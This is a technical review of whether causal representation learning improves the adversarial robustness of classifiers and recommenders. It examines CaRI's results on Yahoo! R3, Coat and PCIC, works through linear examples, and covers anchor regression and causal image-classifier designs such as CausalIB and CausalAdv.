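The adversarial version of CaRI uses PGD to perturb the latent code $z$ to $z'$ within a budget $\beta$. The 2022 version writes the full training objective, which the model maximises, as

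$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y|z')\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1}, I)\big) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y|\bar z')\big]$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $\bar z'$ is a perturbed version of the shifted code. The middle term takes the place of $I(Z;X)$. The usual variational penalty is centred at zero, but here the centre, called the prior mean, depends on the label. It is 0 in every coordinate for examples labelled 0, and 1 in every coordinate for examples labelled 1.

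The plain model uses only the first term. r-CVAE uses the first two, so it differs from CaRI only in lacking the intervention term. All three models have a two-layer encoder, which produces a 64-number code, and a two-layer predictor. "Ordinary training" below means training with the same objective but with $\beta = 0$.

### What happened on the three datasets

Yahoo! R3 contains ratings of 1,000 songs by 14,877 users. Its i.i.d. test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, has ratings of songs that the users chose. A second test set has ratings of songs picked at random. Coat, which contains ratings of 300 coats, has the same two kinds of test set. PCIC has film ratings from 1,000 users, with self-chosen films for training and random ones for testing. For Yahoo! R3 and PCIC, the model receives only a user number and an item number. For Coat, it receives features describing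 the user and the coat.

The training budget was 0.2 on Yahoo! R3 and 0.1 on the other two datasets. The attacked test scores presumably use the same budgets, although this isn't stated in either version. Each table cell lists the figure for ordinary training first and adversarial training second, both with the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Test set | Model | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Clean accuracy (%) |
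|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3, i.i.d. | Plain | 0.733 → 0.500 | 0.627 → 0.500 | 74.8 → 60.0 |
| | r-CVAE | 0.749 → 0.734 | 0.719 → 0.718 | 75.2 → 70.9 |
| | CaRI | 0.750 → 0.738 | 0.719 → 0.721 | 75.0 → 71.7 |
| Yahoo! R3, random songs | Plain | 0.620 → 0.500 | 0.521 → 0.500 | 61.0 → 45.1 |
| | r-CVAE | 0.625 → 0.619 | 0.586 → 0.589 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| | CaRI | 0.629 → 0.624 | 0.597 → 0.599 | 62.6 → 62.8 |
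| PCIC, random films | Plain | 0.618 → 0.553 | 0.523 → 0.539 | 65.2 → 58.8 |
| | r-CVAE | 0.636 → 0.636 | 0.614 → 0.609 | 67.8 → 67.3 |
| | CaRI | 0.645 → 0.639 | 0.615 → 0.623 | 68.2 → 67.6 |
| Coat, i.i.d. | Plain | 0.719 → 0.716 | 0.491 → 0.703 | 72.2 → 72.3 |
| | r-CVAE | 0.711 → 0.715 | 0.703 → 0.711 | 71.8 → 72.2 |
| | CaRI | 0.728 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.721 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
| Coat, random coats | Plain | 0.566 → 0.559 | 0.387 → 0.548 | 57.2 → 55.7 |
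| | r-CVAE | 0.566 → 0.563 | 0.553 → 0.559 | 56.4 → 55.9 |
| | CaRI | 0.571 → 0.571 | 0.564 → 0.565 | 57.2 → 56.8 |

On Yahoo! R3, the plain model collapsed, with an AUC of exactly 0.5 both with and without an attack. Its accuracies, 60% on songs that users chose and 45% on random ones, could also result from giving the same answer for every song, since people presumably choose songs they expect to like.

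The opposite happened on Coat. Adversarial training raised the plain model's attacked AUC from below chance to 0.703 and lowered its clean AUC by only 0.003, so it worked as intended without any causal representation. The result on PCIC was in between, as the plain model lost about half of its advantage over chance.

CaRI also loses clean performance. On the i.i.d. Yahoo! R3 test, its accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 75.0% to 71.7%, while its AUC fell by only 0.012. The ranking of examples barely changed, so much of the lost accuracy may come from a changed cut-off, as with the shift in predictions towards the majority class. CaRI lost 0.6 points of accuracy on PCIC and 0.2 on the i.i.d. Coat test.

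On Yahoo! R3, adversarial training lowered CaRI's clean accuracy but barely improved its accuracy under attack, which rose from 70.99% to 71.07%. CaRI was already about as robust to this attack with ordinary training as with adversarial training, and so was r-CVAE. Most of the protection must therefore come from something both models have even without adversarial training.

### How much does the intervention term add?

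Yang and colleagues present r-CVAE as the test of the intervention term. On the i.i.d. Yahoo! R3 data, adversarially trained r-CVAE had a clean AUC of 0.734, 0.234 above the collapsed plain model, and CaRI was 0.238 above it. The intervention term therefore accounts for less than 2% of CaRI's gain over the plain model. Under the $\ell_2$ norm it accounts for none of the gain, because r-CVAE's clean AUC was 0.7376 and CaRI's was 0.7374.

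The study reports the spread over five runs for CaRI and r-CVAE, but not for the plain model. On the i.i.d. Yahoo! R3 test, the 0.0037 difference between CaRI and r-CVAE is more than twice the larger of the two spreads, so it is probably real, though small. On PCIC, the difference is 0.0027 and the spreads are about 0.007, so it could easily be due to chance.

The term's clearest benefit is on Coat, where no model collapsed. After adversarial training, CaRI's clean AUC on the i.i.d. test was 0.013 higher than r-CVAE's, with spreads below 0.003. The difference was larger with ordinary training, at 0.018, so the term seems to improve the model in general on this dataset. It doesn't reduce the drop in clean AUC caused by adversarial training.

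The causal representation may matter more under stronger attacks. Yang and colleagues also trained with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that CaRI and r-CVAE were close at small budgets. On Yahoo! R3, CaRI's lead in attacked AUC grew steadily with the budget. On PCIC, the lead was largest at 0.5 and was gone at 0.7. This is hard to explain if CaRI had found the stable causes and r-CVAE hadn't.

Yang and colleagues separately tested whether the code holds the causes. They simulated 500 examples per setting, with five parents, five non-descendants and five descendants, and measured how strongly the code depended on each group. CaRI's code depended more on the parents than the plain model's did, but it depended only slightly less on the other two groups than on the parents. They compared CaRI only with the plain model here, so the bottleneck or the label-dependent prior could have produced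 the difference without the intervention term.

### What the label-dependent prior does

The prior means of the two classes are one unit apart in every coordinate. Half that distance, 0.5, is well above the budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The code has 64 coordinates, so the means are 8 units apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. If the encoder placed its codes at these means, no attack within either budget could make one class look like the other.

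The encoder can't quite do that, since it doesn't see the label. Suppose a certain user has a 70% chance of liking a certain song. If the encoder outputs the mean $m$ in one coordinate, the part of the expected penalty that depends on $m$ is

$$0.7 \cdot \frac{(m-1)^2}{2} + 0.3 \cdot \frac{m^2}{2}$$

which is smallest at $m = 0.7$. The penalty therefore trains each of the 64 coordinates to estimate the probability of a positive label. This is ordinary supervised learning on unperturbed inputs, even though it appears in the objective as a limit on information. It gives r-CVAE and CaRI something like the clean loss that protected He and colleagues' recommendation model.

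It also means the classes may end up much less than one unit apart. If the penalty alone determined the codes, and the estimated log-odds were normally distributed within each of two equally common classes with an AUC of 0.75, the average codes would differ by only about 0.19 per coordinate. Half of that is less than the Yahoo! R3 budget of 0.2. The prediction loss can push the codes further apart, but Yang and colleagues don't report the distances, so the separation of the prior means is only a plausible part of the explanation.

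Another of their baselines, an information bottleneck model trained without an attack, supports this. In its standard form, that model's penalty is centred at zero for both classes. On the i.i.d. tests, its attacked AUC was 0.636 for Yahoo! R3 and 0.602 for Coat, compared with 0.719 and 0.703 for r-CVAE with ordinary training. If they used the standard form, the main difference between these two models is r-CVAE's label-dependent prior, which would then account for about 90% of r-CVAE's advantage in attacked AUC over the plain model on Yahoo! R3 and about half of it on Coat. They don't report an adversarially trained version of the bottleneck model, which would show whether a penalty without label information also prevents the collapse.

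Given the prior, the shift in the 2022 version also has a simple interpretation. A code near 0, from an example labelled 0, moves to about 0.8, and a code near 1 moves to about 0.2. The predictor then learns that a code of 0.8 doesn't belong to class 0 and that a code of 0.2 doesn't belong to class 1. It would learn much the same thing from real codes of the other class. On this interpretation, the intervention term helps the predictor separate the classes, and no causal explanation is needed.

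### Why did the plain model collapse?

The attack budget may not have been too large for the task. On the i.i.d. Yahoo! R3 test, the plain model with ordinary training was 62.5% accurate under attack, compared with 60.0% for the collapsed model. If both faced the same attack, a more robust predictor existed and adversarial training didn't produce it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because adversarial training minimises worst-case loss rather than the number of errors, and the constant predictor could still have had the lower loss.

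Both versions of the study mention that some implementations of the attack block the gradient between the predictor and the encoder. This can happen when the attack treats the encoder's output as a fixed starting vector, which disconnects the perturbed output from the encoder. The prediction loss then trains only the predictor. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for the label-dependent prior, which trains the encoder without going through the attack.

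The plain model has no such penalty. If the gradient was blocked in the reported runs, its encoder kept its random starting weights throughout adversarial training. That would explain the contrast between the datasets. On Yahoo! R3, an untrained encoder turns each user and song number into a random vector that carries no information about taste, so the predictor has almost nothing to learn from. On Coat, an untrained encoder still passes on the descriptive features, which a trained predictor can use. PCIC also has only user and item numbers, but it has far fewer users, so a predictor may learn a little from their random vectors.

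This explanation is an inference from the results. Neither version states whether the gradient was blocked in the reported runs, and the public code repository, *CaRI* by ymy4323460, has no published release linking a particular version of the code to the tables. Checking whether the plain model's encoder weights changed during adversarial training would settle the question.

If the gradient was blocked, the causal account is even weaker. The intervention term also acts through the predictor, so its gradient would never have reached the encoder, and it could not have removed spurious features from the code. The encoders of r-CVAE and CaRI would both have learned from the label-dependent penalty alone, which would explain why the two models score so similarly.

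The plain model could also have collapsed with the gradient intact. At the start of training, the codes for user and song numbers carry no information about the label. If the first signal they pick up is smaller than the perturbation, the predictor learns to ignore the codes. It then passes almost no gradient back to the encoder, which never improves. Liu and colleagues' image networks got stuck near a constant answer in a similar way, and raising the perturbation budget gradually helped. Yang and colleagues don't report trying this with the plain model. A plain model trained this way would be a fairer baseline for CaRI than one that may never have started to learn.

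### How far to trust the attacked scores

The attacked AUCs don't show which model is more robust, because the models' codes may differ in scale. The label-dependent prior pulls the codes of r-CVAE and CaRI towards means of 0 and 1, while nothing fixes the scale of the plain model's codes. Correcting for this would require the distances between the class means, which the study doesn't give.

The $\ell_\infty$ attack may also have been weak. Every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.1 is also within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, so the strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack does at least as much damage as the strongest $\ell_2$ attack. But on the i.i.d. Coat test, the plain model with ordinary training had an attacked AUC of 0.491 under $\ell_\infty$ and only 0.364 under $\ell_2$. On Yahoo! R3 the scores were almost equal (0.627 and 0.626), although an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of a 64-number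 code can be eight times as long. PGD probably missed many damaging $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and neither version gives the number of steps. The clean scores don't depend on the attack, so the collapse is better established than any model's robustness.

The attacks also don't correspond to anything a user of the system could do. Nobody can change a user number slightly, and someone who wanted to manipulate song recommendations would create false accounts or submit false ratings. Yang and colleagues attacked only the codes. Coat's descriptive features would have allowed an attack on the input, which would also have tested whether the encoder filters out or amplifies small changes.

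## Should causal features be expected to resist small perturbations?

Causal features should not, in general, be expected to resist small perturbations. A model that uses only the causes of the label is safe when the link between the label and some other feature breaks. But a small perturbation distorts the feature values the model computes from its input, and it can distort the value of a cause as easily as that of any other feature. The case for causal features is much stronger when an attacker can change only features that don't cause the label.

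### The argument and its premises

Most classifiers infer causes from effects. In handwriting recognition, for example, the digit a writer has in mind causes the marks on the page, and the classifier infers the digit from the marks. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, call this anti-causal learning. They argue that a causal mechanism stays the same when its inputs change, but a learned inverse of the mechanism may fail on unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial ones. They knew of only one attack on a seemingly causal model, a variational autoencoder, and they attribute the attack's success to the encoder, which also infers causes from effects.

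Kilbertus and colleagues' remedy is to search through the possible causes of an input. Suppose a program can render any object from any angle exactly as it would appear in a photograph. To classify a photograph, the program renders one object after another until an image matches, then returns that object's name. They show that this classifier cannot be fooled if the causal model is known and deterministic and the list of causes is finite.

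That guarantee is weaker than robust accuracy. An attacker can change a few pixels to create a photograph that no object would produce. The search then ends without an answer, which robust accuracy counts as a failure. A search that accepted the closest match would always answer, but it would be safe only if images of different classes were far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues needed the same condition for their nearest-image classifier.

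A simpler version of the argument needs no search. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a predictor that approximates the mechanism producing the label should stay valid under every intervention the causal model allows, so adversarial examples should be harder to find. Others go further and blame spurious correlations for adversarial vulnerability in general, as Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, do. To conclude from this that a model using only causes would be safe, one needs four premises:

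- Attacks succeed because the model relies on features that don't cause the label.
- The model can observe the causes or recover them from its input.
- The attacker's changes are interventions under which the causal mechanism still holds.
- The trained model matches the mechanism closely. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* concedes in a footnote that attacks may exploit errors in the approximation.

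Whether the model can observe the causes depends on how the data came about. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes three ways a set of handwritten digits could have been produced. If a writer receives a list of labels and draws them, the label causes the image. If the writer chooses the digits and records the labels, the writer's intention causes both the image and the label. If someone looks at finished images and labels them, the image causes the label.

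In the first two cases no pixel causes the label, so there are no causal inputs to select. Medical images are often like this. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of a disease that causes the patterns in a chest X-ray. In the third case the pixels the labeller uses do cause the label, but an attacker who can change every pixel can change those too.

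### The claim that causality resolves the conflict

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *Position*. They say that causal reasoning resolves the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because the causes of the label, unlike shortcuts, stay predictive under interventions. They use "robustness" to mean that a model's loss stays bounded across a family of environments, such as hospitals with different equipment. They also propose judging models by interventional accuracy, which is accuracy after an intervention has changed the data, instead of by clean accuracy, which may still be lower for a causal model.

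Tsipras and colleagues' work, cited as an example of the conflict, concerns a different problem. The weak features in their model fail only under attack. The label generates these features as well as the strong one, so choosing features by their causal role would not separate the two kinds.

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate their position with simulated data on hospital readmissions. A patient's age group affects laboratory results and insurance type, and all three affect readmission. The hospital's policy also affects readmission, while its equipment adds an artefact to the records that does not affect readmission. The explicit causal model uses only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity. A second method is given less information about the causal structure but trains on data from many simulated hospitals.

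The explicit causal model was the most accurate, but it was also the only one given the hospital's identity, which the others had to infer from the artefact. On a hospital left out of training, the second method did better than the explicit causal model, so the variety of the training data mattered more there than knowledge of the causal graph. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge both points, and that they tested a single simulated system with one set of coefficients. They did not test small worst-case perturbations, so the simulation is not evidence about adversarial training.

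### A linear example

Two inputs are enough to separate the two kinds of robustness. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$, and let $X_2$ be an effect of $Y$:

$$Y = X_1 + W, \qquad X_2 = Y + V$$

The noise terms $W$ and $V$ are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The causal predictor, $X_1$, has a mean squared error of 1. The most accurate predictor is $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$, with an error of 0.2. It gives more weight to the effect, $X_2$, because $X_2$ is a more precise measurement of $Y$ than $X_1$ is. Restricting the model to causes makes the clean error five times as large.

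Now suppose that an attacker can move each input by up to $\epsilon$ after seeing the example. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove a formula for the worst-case error of a linear predictor on Gaussian data. Rearranged, it is

$$\sigma^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\|\theta\|\,\sigma + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$$

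where $\sigma^2$ is the clean error and $\|\theta\|$ measures the size of the weights. When the attacker can move every input by $\epsilon$, $\|\theta\|$ is the sum of the absolute weights. It equals 1 for both predictors, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move either prediction by 0.5. The causal predictor starts with the larger error and ends with the larger error, 2.05 against 0.81. The formula depends only on the clean error and the size of the weights, and a feature's causal role doesn't enter into it.

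The result reverses if $X_2$ shifts by 3 for every example, perhaps because a measuring device has lost its calibration. The causal predictor ignores $X_2$, so its error stays at 1, while the other predictor's error rises to 5.96.

The third predictor in the table minimises the worst-case error at a budget of 0.5 when $X_1$ has a variance of 1. It gives $X_1$ no weight and $X_2$ a weight of about 0.78.

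| Situation | Causal predictor | Most accurate predictor | Adversarially trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Attacker moves both inputs by up to 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Attacker moves only $X_2$ by up to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| $X_2$ shifts by 3 for every example | 1.00 | 5.96 | 5.74 |

The causal predictor fails against the small attack because the attacker changes only the model's input, not the cause itself. If someone really raised $X_1$ by 0.5, $Y$ would also rise by 0.5 and the causal predictor's error would stay at 1. Under the attack, $Y$ stays the same while the input changes, and a causal model does not guarantee that a predictor will work when its inputs are wrong.

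### Adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

In the example, adversarial training discards the cause and keeps the effect. Moayeri and colleagues studied when this happens, using linear regression with two core features, which determine the label, and three spurious features that correlate with them. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, training with a larger perturbation budget made the model rely more on the spurious features. The attacker has to divide an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budget among the inputs, so a model's predictions are harder to change when it spreads its weight over more features.

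An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move every input by the full budget, so spreading the weight brings no such advantage. Under this attack, reliance on the spurious features grew only when they varied on a larger scale than the core features, which makes a fixed perturbation smaller relative to their variation. The two-input example meets this condition because $X_2$ has a standard deviation of 1.5 and $X_1$ of 1. Rescaling $X_2$ to a standard deviation of 1 would return some weight to $X_1$.

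Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The 20 classifiers covered two architectures (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two norms and five perturbation budgets for each norm.

One test used ImageNet-9, which groups some of ImageNet's images into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. It measured how much accuracy fell when the new background came from a random class instead of another image of the same class. Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ perturbations, and five of the ten trained with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, had a larger drop than the ordinary networks. For a ResNet-50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

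A second test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of training images but only half of test images. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final layer on this dataset. All ten $\ell_2$ adversarially trained networks, and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ ones, had a larger accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than the corresponding ordinary network.

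Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images, which could explain some of their failures on unusual ones. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on two harder test sets by accuracy on ImageNet. For ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions but leaves objects in their usual surroundings, the ratio was about the same for robust and ordinary networks. For ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, the ratio was lower for robust networks. Robust networks therefore lost more accuracy where familiar correlations broke, although ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background.

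The evidence is strong for $\ell_2$ training but weak for $\ell_\infty$ training, which most published CIFAR-10 results use. Five or six networks out of ten is about what we would expect by chance if $\ell_\infty$ training had no effect on the use of backgrounds. The Waterbirds test also shows only which features a new final layer can use from a frozen network, not what a network would learn from adversarial training on Waterbirds itself.

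In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10. They tinted most images from five classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green, then trained ResNet-18s, varying the proportion of images whose tint matched their class. The test images had the same correlation as the training images. A stronger correlation raised clean accuracy, and raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. This contradicts the premise that attacks succeed because models rely on spurious features. A tint that covers the whole image can be harder for a small perturbation to reverse than the details of an animal's shape.

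Later work found cases where the effect goes the other way. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed a simplified form of adversarial training in which they fitted one classifier to clean data, used it to perturb the data, and fitted a second classifier to the result. They used Gaussian features, one that always matched the label's class and one that matched it in only a certain share of the training examples.

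When that share was moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduced the second classifier's reliance on the spurious feature and improved its accuracy on balanced test data. When the spurious feature nearly always matched the label, the perturbations helped only if the core feature separated the classes easily. Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, but only on synthetic data. Whether adversarial training favours causal features depends on the norm, the strength of the spurious correlation, and how easily each feature separates the classes.

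### Protection against shifts of limited size

The causal predictor and the predictor that is most accurate on ordinary data are the two ends of a range. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the theorem that best supports using the causal predictor. In a linear causal model, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over all interventions on the inputs, however strong. But real shifts are seldom unlimited, and a model fitted to withstand unlimited shifts is less accurate on ordinary and mildly shifted data.

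Anchor regression prepares for shifts up to a chosen size. It needs an anchor, which is a variable from outside the system that shifts the training data, such as the laboratory batch that a sample came from. Let $R$ be the prediction error, and let $R_A$ be the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict. The method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - R_A)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_A^2\big]$$

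With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the label only through the inputs and has no link to hidden common causes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case squared error over shifts in the anchor's directions whose squared size is at most $\gamma$ times that seen in training.

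In their example, a hidden variable $H$ influences both the input and the label:

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$$

The anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and the noise terms each have variance 1. Raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives about 1.67, because $H$ tends to be high when $X$ is high. If a shift of size $t$ replaces the anchor in new data, a predictor with coefficient $b$ has a mean squared error of $(b-1)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1$.

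| Predictor | Coefficient | Error at $t=1$, as in training | Error at $t=1.8$ | Error at $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal predictor is better than least squares only for shifts larger than 2, and better than this version of anchor regression only for shifts larger than about 3.5. In a different example, where the shift affects the hidden variable instead of the input, the causal predictor has a larger error than least squares at every shift size.

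These guarantees don't carry over to adversarial attacks, even small ones. The shifts in the theorem are independent of the noise in each example, whereas an attacker chooses a change for each example that increases the prediction's existing error. In the two-input example, shifting $X_2$ by 0.5 for every example raises the most accurate predictor's error from 0.20 to 0.36. An attacker who chooses the direction of the shift separately for each example raises it to 0.65.

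Random measurement error is more like a small perturbation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the best protection against measurement errors of limited variance is a penalty on the squared weights. Like the weight term in Moayeri and colleagues' formula, this penalty applies to causal and non-causal features alike.

Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, extend the approach to nonlinear data. Their method, CIRRL, first trains an encoder and decoder on data from several environments, one of which serves as a reference. It then fits a linear predictor to the latent codes by minimising

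$$L_0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e\,(L_e - L_0)$$

where $L_0$ is the squared error in the reference environment, $L_e$ the error in environment $e$, and $\omega_e$ that environment's weight. A larger $\gamma$ again protects against larger shifts.

Sola and colleagues prove that no other finite-variance predictor that takes $X$ as input has a lower worst-case error over the chosen range of shifts. The proof assumes that the true latent variables follow a linear causal model, that the encoder recovers them up to a linear transformation and a constant, and that the noise and the shifts have elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. It also assumes that a shift changes the average label only through the latent variables. The shifts act on the latent variables and the label before the input is generated, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the input afterward.

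CIRRL was tested on simulated data and on measurements of gene activity in human cells. In the cell data, the model predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others. It trained on 11,485 reference samples and on ten environments, in each of which researchers had perturbed one of the ten genes. In the test environments, they had perturbed other genes. CIRRL generally had lower errors than ordinary training, especially with a larger $\gamma$, though the benefit levelled off once $\gamma$ exceeded about 10.

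Sola and colleagues also tested invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to find a predictor that works equally well in every environment and withstands arbitrarily strong shifts. It did worse than ordinary training on the simulated data, and they suggest this may be because the shifts were finite. The result agrees with the linear theory, in which protecting fully against unlimited shifts is a poor choice when the actual shifts are moderate.

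### When the attacker can move only non-causal features

Defenders of causal features can reasonably reply that the linear example let the attacker alter the measured value of the cause, which is difficult in some applications. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* considers a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. An applicant who wants a better score could pay off existing debt or move to a richer neighbourhood. Paying off debt probably does make repayment more likely, so the score should rise, but moving probably doesn't. If the score used only causal features, moving wouldn't change it, and applicants could raise it only by becoming more likely to repay, as long as they couldn't misreport their debts.

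In the linear example, if the attacker can likewise move only $X_2$, the causal predictor's error stays at 1 at any budget, while the most accurate predictor's error grows without limit as the budget increases. The causal predictor does better once the budget exceeds about 0.76. Below that, the most accurate predictor is better even under attack, because using $X_2$ reduces its error by more than the attack increases it.

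In this setting, adversarial training also arrives at the causal predictor without being given the causal structure. The attacker can exploit only the weight on $X_2$, so training reduces that weight as the budget grows. According to the formula, the weight reaches zero at a budget of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. The adversarially trained predictor is then exactly $X_1$, the causal predictor, with a clean error of 1.00. Knowing the causal structure in advance removes the need to learn it from training, but the loss of clean accuracy is the same.

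For photographs, the answer depends on whether "feature" means the object's actual shape or the encoder's estimate of it. A change of 8/255 leaves the frog's shape as it was, so in the first sense the attacker has arguably moved only nuisance factors. But the classifier receives pixels, and its encoder has to estimate the shape from them, so an attacker can change the estimate without changing the shape. Kilbertus and colleagues also locate the failure in the encoder when they explain the attack on the variational autoencoder. The causal argument applies to images only if the part of the latent code that holds the causes stays nearly constant when an attacker changes the pixels.

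## Do causal image classifiers keep more accuracy under attack?

At equal robustness, causal image classifiers keep at most a little more clean accuracy than plain adversarially trained ones. In published comparisons on CIFAR-10, the gain ranges from roughly zero to three points, and the largest gain comes from a comparison with a weak baseline. When a rival group tested three of the causal designs with AutoAttack, all three had lower clean and robust accuracy than a plain adversarially trained model, although faulty training may explain part of that result.

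Each design tries to keep the model's representation of the label's causes stable when an attacker changes the pixels. CAMA and the causal information bottleneck do this without adversarial training. CausalAdv, DICE and HICAT add a causal component to adversarial training, so their gain is the improvement over the same training without it.

### A variable for the manipulation

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) describes CAMA, a variational autoencoder that reserves part of its latent code for manipulations of the image. In this model, an image $x$ has three causes: its label $y$, a manipulation $m$ such as a shift to the left, and a variable $z$ for everything else, such as the thickness of a handwritten stroke.

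$$p(x,y,z,m) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x \mid y,z,m)$$

A decoder generates the image from all three. For unaltered training images, $m$ stays at zero. For deliberately altered images, the encoder infers $m$. If a handwritten 7 shifts five pixels to the left, $m$ should change while $y$ and $z$ stay the same. To classify a new image, the model estimates how probable the image is under each label and returns the label that makes it most probable. CAMA can also fine-tune itself on altered images it receives after training.

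CAMA was more robust than ordinary discriminative networks to manipulations absent from its training data. That comparison didn't involve adversarial training, so it doesn't measure whether CAMA has higher clean accuracy than an adversarially trained network at equal robustness.

The design may also not carry over to worst-case attacks. A few numbers can describe a shift, but an attacker on CIFAR-10 can freely change 3,072 pixel values, and $m$ can account for these changes only if the decoder has learned to produce such patterns. The attacker can also target the encoder, as in the earlier attack on a variational autoencoder.

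### Noise as an instrument

The causal information bottleneck, or CausalIB, comes from Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. Like CaRI, it extends the information bottleneck. Hua and colleagues assume that an unobserved style $s$ affects both the features $x$ and the prediction $y$. To separate the two routes they use an instrumental variable, a quantity that is independent of the style and affects the prediction only through the features. Their instrument is random noise $r$, which they add to the features inside the network:

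$$x = w_{sx}\,s + w_{rx}\,r + u_x, \qquad y = w_{xy}\,x + w_{sy}\,s + u_y$$

Two noise draws for the same image share the same style, so the style cancels out of the difference:

$$y_i - y_j = w_{xy}\,(x_i - x_j)$$

Each draw therefore gives an estimate of the slope $w_{xy}$, and training penalises disagreement between the estimates.

The algebra is right, but the slope measures how the network responds to noise in its own code, whether that code represents the animal or the pasture. Even if all the estimates agree, the prediction still contains the term $w_{sy}\,s$. In effect, the penalty makes the network respond evenly to random changes, much as RPAT does for adversarial changes.

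CausalIB was more robust than the ordinary information bottleneck, but it lost more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an old and small convolutional network, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.60% to 28.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.93% to 91.76%. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, it raised robust accuracy from 8.49% to 20.12% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.48% to 52.58%, compared with 70.1% without a defence. Hua and colleagues list this further loss of clean accuracy on complex data among the method's shortcomings. Too large a weight on the causal penalty can also lower both clean and robust accuracy. On MNIST, raising the weight from 0.05 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 98.85% to 92.69% and made the network less robust.

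Adversarial training produced a far more robust model than CausalIB did. The same AlexNet, trained with 20-step PGD, had 85.39% clean accuracy and 61.20% robust accuracy under that attack, compared with 91.76% and 35.89% for CausalIB. Their robust accuracies are too far apart to tell what CausalIB's clean accuracy would be at equal robustness. The 61.20% is also surprisingly high for such a small network. A ResNet-18 in the CausalAdv experiments reached only 51.92% under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget, so Hua and colleagues' attack may have been weaker.

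### A second classifier for style

In CausalAdv's causal graph, two independent groups of causes produce an image. Content determines the label, and style covers everything else. Once the image is known, the two become correlated: if a brown patch isn't the camel, it is probably sand. A classifier can therefore predict the label partly from style. Zhang, Gong and colleagues conclude that attacks exploit this link, but that follows largely from their assumption that an imperceptible perturbation doesn't change the content.

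CausalAdv separates style from content using the last layer of the classifier. The encoder of a ResNet-18 produces a code of 512 numbers, and a matrix turns the code into ten class scores. The scores therefore depend on at most ten directions in the 512-dimensional space. CausalAdv treats these directions as content and projects the code onto the orthogonal directions to obtain the style. Content and style are statistically independent if the code has a Gaussian distribution and "orthogonal" is defined using its covariance.

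A second classifier $g$ then predicts the label from the style $s(x)$, alongside the main classifier $h$. With $x'$ as the attacked image and $\ell$ as the loss, training minimises

$$\ell\big(h(x'),y\big) + \gamma\,\ell\big(h(x),y\big) + \lambda\Big[\ell\big(g(s(x')),y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(g(s(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

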